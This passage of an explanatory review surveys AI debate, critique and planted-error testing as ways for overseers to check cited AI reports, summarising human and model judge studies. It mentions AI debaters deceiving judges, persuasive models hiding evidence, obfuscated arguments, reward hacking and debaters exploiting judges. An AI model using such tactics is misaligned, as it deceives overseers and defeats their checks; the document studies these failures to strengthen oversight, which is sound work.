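The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

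Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a judge can test a claim about code more directly than a claim about what a paper means. Still, the results suggest that an overseer should ask for one careful critique before trying a long exchange, and should open the passages the critic quotes.

### Debate over a text the judge cannot see

In a debate, two models or people argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using a protocol that suits citation checking well.

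1. The judge receives a question about a story and two possible answers, one of them right. The judge never sees the story.
2. Two debaters who have the story each defend one answer. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotation. Software highlights quotations that match the story exactly, so the judge knows that those words are genuine.
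4. The judge gives a probability for each answer and can put questions to the debaters.
5. The judge then stops or asks for another round, which costs a small penalty.

The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gives the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. Without extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. Putting 90% on the right answer scores −0.15, and putting 90% on the wrong one scores −3.32, so overstating confidence is a bad strategy.

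For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge. An overseer reading a cited report is too, because the same model chose the evidence and drew the conclusions. The experiments exaggerate the danger, though, since few report-writing models are deliberately wrong half the time.

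### The reading experiments of 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts. Most of the texts were science fiction stories of several thousand words, so judges could not answer from general knowledge.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Workers did better when they also saw short extracts chosen by people who had read the story, but adding a written argument for each answer did not help further. One possible reason was that the arguments did not respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counterarguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment, but the arguments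 still didn't help.

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions. Khan and colleagues then ran a larger study with model debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and both human and model judges. Each debate lasted three rounds and ran to at most 900 words in total.

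| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | One expert | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one turn | 90 seconds, plus extracts | 72–74% | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish, two turns | Up to 5 minutes, plus extracts | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael, human experts | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael, GPT-4 as expert | Quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
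| Khan, human judges | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan, model judges | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The ranges in the top row cover different ways of choosing the wrong answer. Debate closed about 60% of the gap for Khan and colleagues' model judges, which scored 92.5% with the full story.

Debate helped mainly when the judge could not read the text. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the gain comes from bringing evidence to the judge, not from better reasoning about it. Bringing evidence would still be very useful to an overseer who will never open most of the sources. The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

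Exact quotations account for much of the benefit. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Some model judges also believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

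Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone experts made them less accurate. A persuasive model can hide evidence when nobody opposes it. When Michael and colleagues had human experts argue unopposed, those defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger.

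### Newer results with stronger models

Debate has also helped people judge real-world claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after consultancy. Even 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

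Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so the experiment tests how well judges weigh arguments but not how well debate exposes a misread source. Khan and colleagues left open whether their method would work for questions that draw on a large body of published research, and the newer experiments don't settle this.

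Truth may also give a debater less of an advantage than the early studies suggest. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for a true claim made less difference to models' persuasiveness than to people's. This advantage could shrink further as models improve. Judges also tend to favor what they already believe. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends that a judge not know which side the untrusted model favors. An overseer can do this by removing any label that shows which side wrote the report.

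### Answering a selective quotation

Suppose one model defends the claim "The tablet works in adults of all ages" and another attacks it. The defender quotes "participants slept longer", and the software confirms that the words are in the paper. The opponent quotes the start of the same sentence, "Among participants under 65", and a line from the results, "We found no effect in participants over 65". The software confirms these quotes too. The judge has now read fewer than 20 words of the paper and can reject the claim without having to trust either model.

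Debate works because the opponent can add whatever the defender left out. The judge still has to trust that one of the debaters will find and quote any decisive passage in the paper.

Debate can fail when the honest debater doesn't bring up the evidence the judge needs. In human debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases. Khan and colleagues report that judges' mistakes most often came from weak arguments by the honest side, usually because it chose quotations badly. The same could happen if one debater quotes a study accurately but omits its result for people over 65. If that result appears only in a table that the opponent's software could not read, the judge will see a true quotation and no reply.

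The judge may also be unable to weigh the evidence. If the defender replies that the older group was too small to show an effect, the judge cannot settle the matter from exact quotations. It can help to ask only whether this trial found that the tablet works in older people. The judge can tell from the quotations that it did not, even without knowing whether the tablet works in that group.

A debate can also leave the judge with a false impression even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a protocol can keep individual reports accurate without controlling what else the transcript conveys. A judge might correctly reject "all ages" but come away believing the tablet is safe, because the defender mentioned it in passing and the opponent had no reason to object.

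Large reviews are harder still to check. If a report cites 300 studies and slightly overstates the findings of most of them, a 900-word debate has room for only three words per study. The opponent can quote a few bad cases, and the defender can call them exceptions, but the judge can't tell from hand-picked cases how common the problem is. A script could draw 20 of the 300 studies at random and make both sides argue about those, which would give the judge a rough estimate of how many are overstated.

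### Obfuscated arguments

Debate is supposed to handle long arguments by breaking them into parts, so that the opponent picks the weakest part and the judge checks only that. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a transcript a judge has to inspect, and proves that in an idealized debate the judge can decide correctly after reading very little. Debate saves the judge time only if the opponent can find the weak part.

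Researchers call the failure of this step the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater builds an argument from many parts, at least one of them false, so that nobody can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains it with an example from number theory. Suppose a debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, and divides the claim into 1,000 parts, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. The opponent can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so at least one part must be false. But the test does not find a factor, and no known method can do so quickly, so the opponent cannot show the judge which part is wrong.

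A single misreading among 300 citations is a much easier problem than real obfuscation. The opponent can open the sources one at a time, so the work grows in proportion to their number, and a program can do it easily. Obfuscation is more likely when a conclusion depends on many small choices, such as which trials to include and how much weight to give each one. A critic might then have good reason to doubt the result but be unable to identify any choice that is plainly wrong.

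In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, splits its argument into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The estimator can cast doubt on the argument without finding the false part. If one part in 100 is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can assign 99% to each, and the prover cannot show that any of these estimates is badly wrong. If the estimates are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 parts are true is only 37% (0.99^100), so the prover gains little from making an argument so complex that it cannot find the flaw itself.

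The guarantee is a mathematical result about idealized debaters, but an overseer can use the same reasoning. If spot checks suggest that 5% of a report's citations are unsupported, and a conclusion depends on all 40 of its citations being sound, the chance that they all are is about 13% (0.95^40). The overseer then has good reason to doubt the conclusion before anyone has found which citation is bad.

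### When the checker makes the author's mistakes

A model that reads sources for the overseer can misread them too. A second model checking the first helps only if it catches what the first missed, and models trained on similar text in similar ways may well miss the same things.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of misreadings, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The chance that both miss a given misreading is

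*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

The table shows the result if each checker misses 30%.

| Correlation between errors | Misreadings that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 29% |

With a correlation of 0.95, the second checker adds almost nothing.

Researchers have measured correlations this high. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked panels of model judges to choose the better of two answers. When every judge on a panel was the same model, the correlation between their errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

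It is less clear how much an overseer gains by using a checker from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, which is a reason to mix developers and architectures. It also found that more accurate models shared more errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. The two studies used different tasks, so both results may be right. Choosing another company's model is an easy precaution, but agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks.

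Changing the type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built for scoring and found that both went wrong in the same places. One possible reason is that both read scope and negation too literally, which would be a serious weakness when checking for lost qualifiers. Another is that the human raters disagreed among themselves, in which case some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers.

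None of these studies measured whether a checker overlooks the misreadings that a report's author made. Checking can still help when the same model writes and checks the report, since Elasky and colleagues saw gains with one model as both proposer and critic. However, the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training on a checker's approval can make the problem worse. Training on debates may reduce this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less gaming of the score than in ordinary training on a model's ratings. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

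### Testing the checker with planted errors

An overseer can test the checker on known errors, since asking it how reliable it is won't settle these doubts. Parrish and colleagues used such tests on their human judges. About one task in ten was a trap that paired the wrong answer with extracts or an argument from an unrelated question. Workers who scored below 60% after at least five of these tasks could not continue, which excluded only 6.2% of workers.

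An overseer can test an AI critic by taking accurately cited sentences from a report, altering them so that they misstate their sources, and mixing them back in. The alterations should match the errors that matter most, such as deleting "in adults under 65" or changing "some" to "most". The critic must have no way to identify the altered sentences except by checking the sources, and the overseer has to remove them afterwards. If the critic catches 45 of 50, its catch rate for that kind of error is about 90%, with a standard error of four percentage points. The overseer needs to measure each kind of error separately, because a critic that catches nearly every reversed result may miss half of the dropped qualifiers.

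Planted errors have the same weakness as the gold labels used to calibrate a verifier, since the measured rate applies only to similar errors. A model that writes planted errors may leave out the kinds it cannot recognize. People should therefore write some of the errors, preferably based on misreadings human readers have found in earlier reports by the same system.

### Dividing the work

With a measured critic, an overseer can give each job to the cheapest checker that can do it.

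1. Scripts look up all 200 citations and search the sources for every quotation.
2. A critic, preferably not the model that wrote the report, reads every source. For each claim, it returns the passage that best supports it and any passage that limits it.
3. A script confirms that the returned passages are in the sources.
4. A person reads the passages, and as much of the source as necessary, for every claim that the critic disputes.
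5. The person also opens the sources behind the few claims on which the main conclusions depend, whether or not the critic objected.
6. Finally, the person checks a random sample of the remaining claims.

Suppose 10 of the 200 claim-citation pairs are misreadings, and the critic disputes 30 pairs, including 7 of the 10. At ten minutes each, a person can read the disputed sources in five hours. A reader who recognizes 60% of misreadings would find 4.2 of them on average, compared with 0.9 if they spent the same five hours on 30 pairs chosen at random. The advantage may be larger in practice, because the critic has already quoted the disputed passage, and the DeepFact experts judged claims much better when they could examine an agent's reasons.

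The random sample protects against a critic that has failed badly. If the critic has missed 34 misreadings among the 170 pairs it accepted, the same reader has a 92% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20. If it has missed only three, the chance is 19%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the critic hasn't failed badly, but it could easily miss a few errors, so the overseer should still read the most important sources.

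How much a person has to read depends on how well the system identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For a report with 200 pairs, a person would have to read 78 sources with the first system and 59 with the second, a difference of about three hours.

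A judge's doubt can also help an overseer decide what to read. When Khan and colleagues set aside every debate in which the human judge was less than 75% confident, the judges were right on 94% of the rest. Somebody would still have to read the text to settle the 35% of questions that were set aside.
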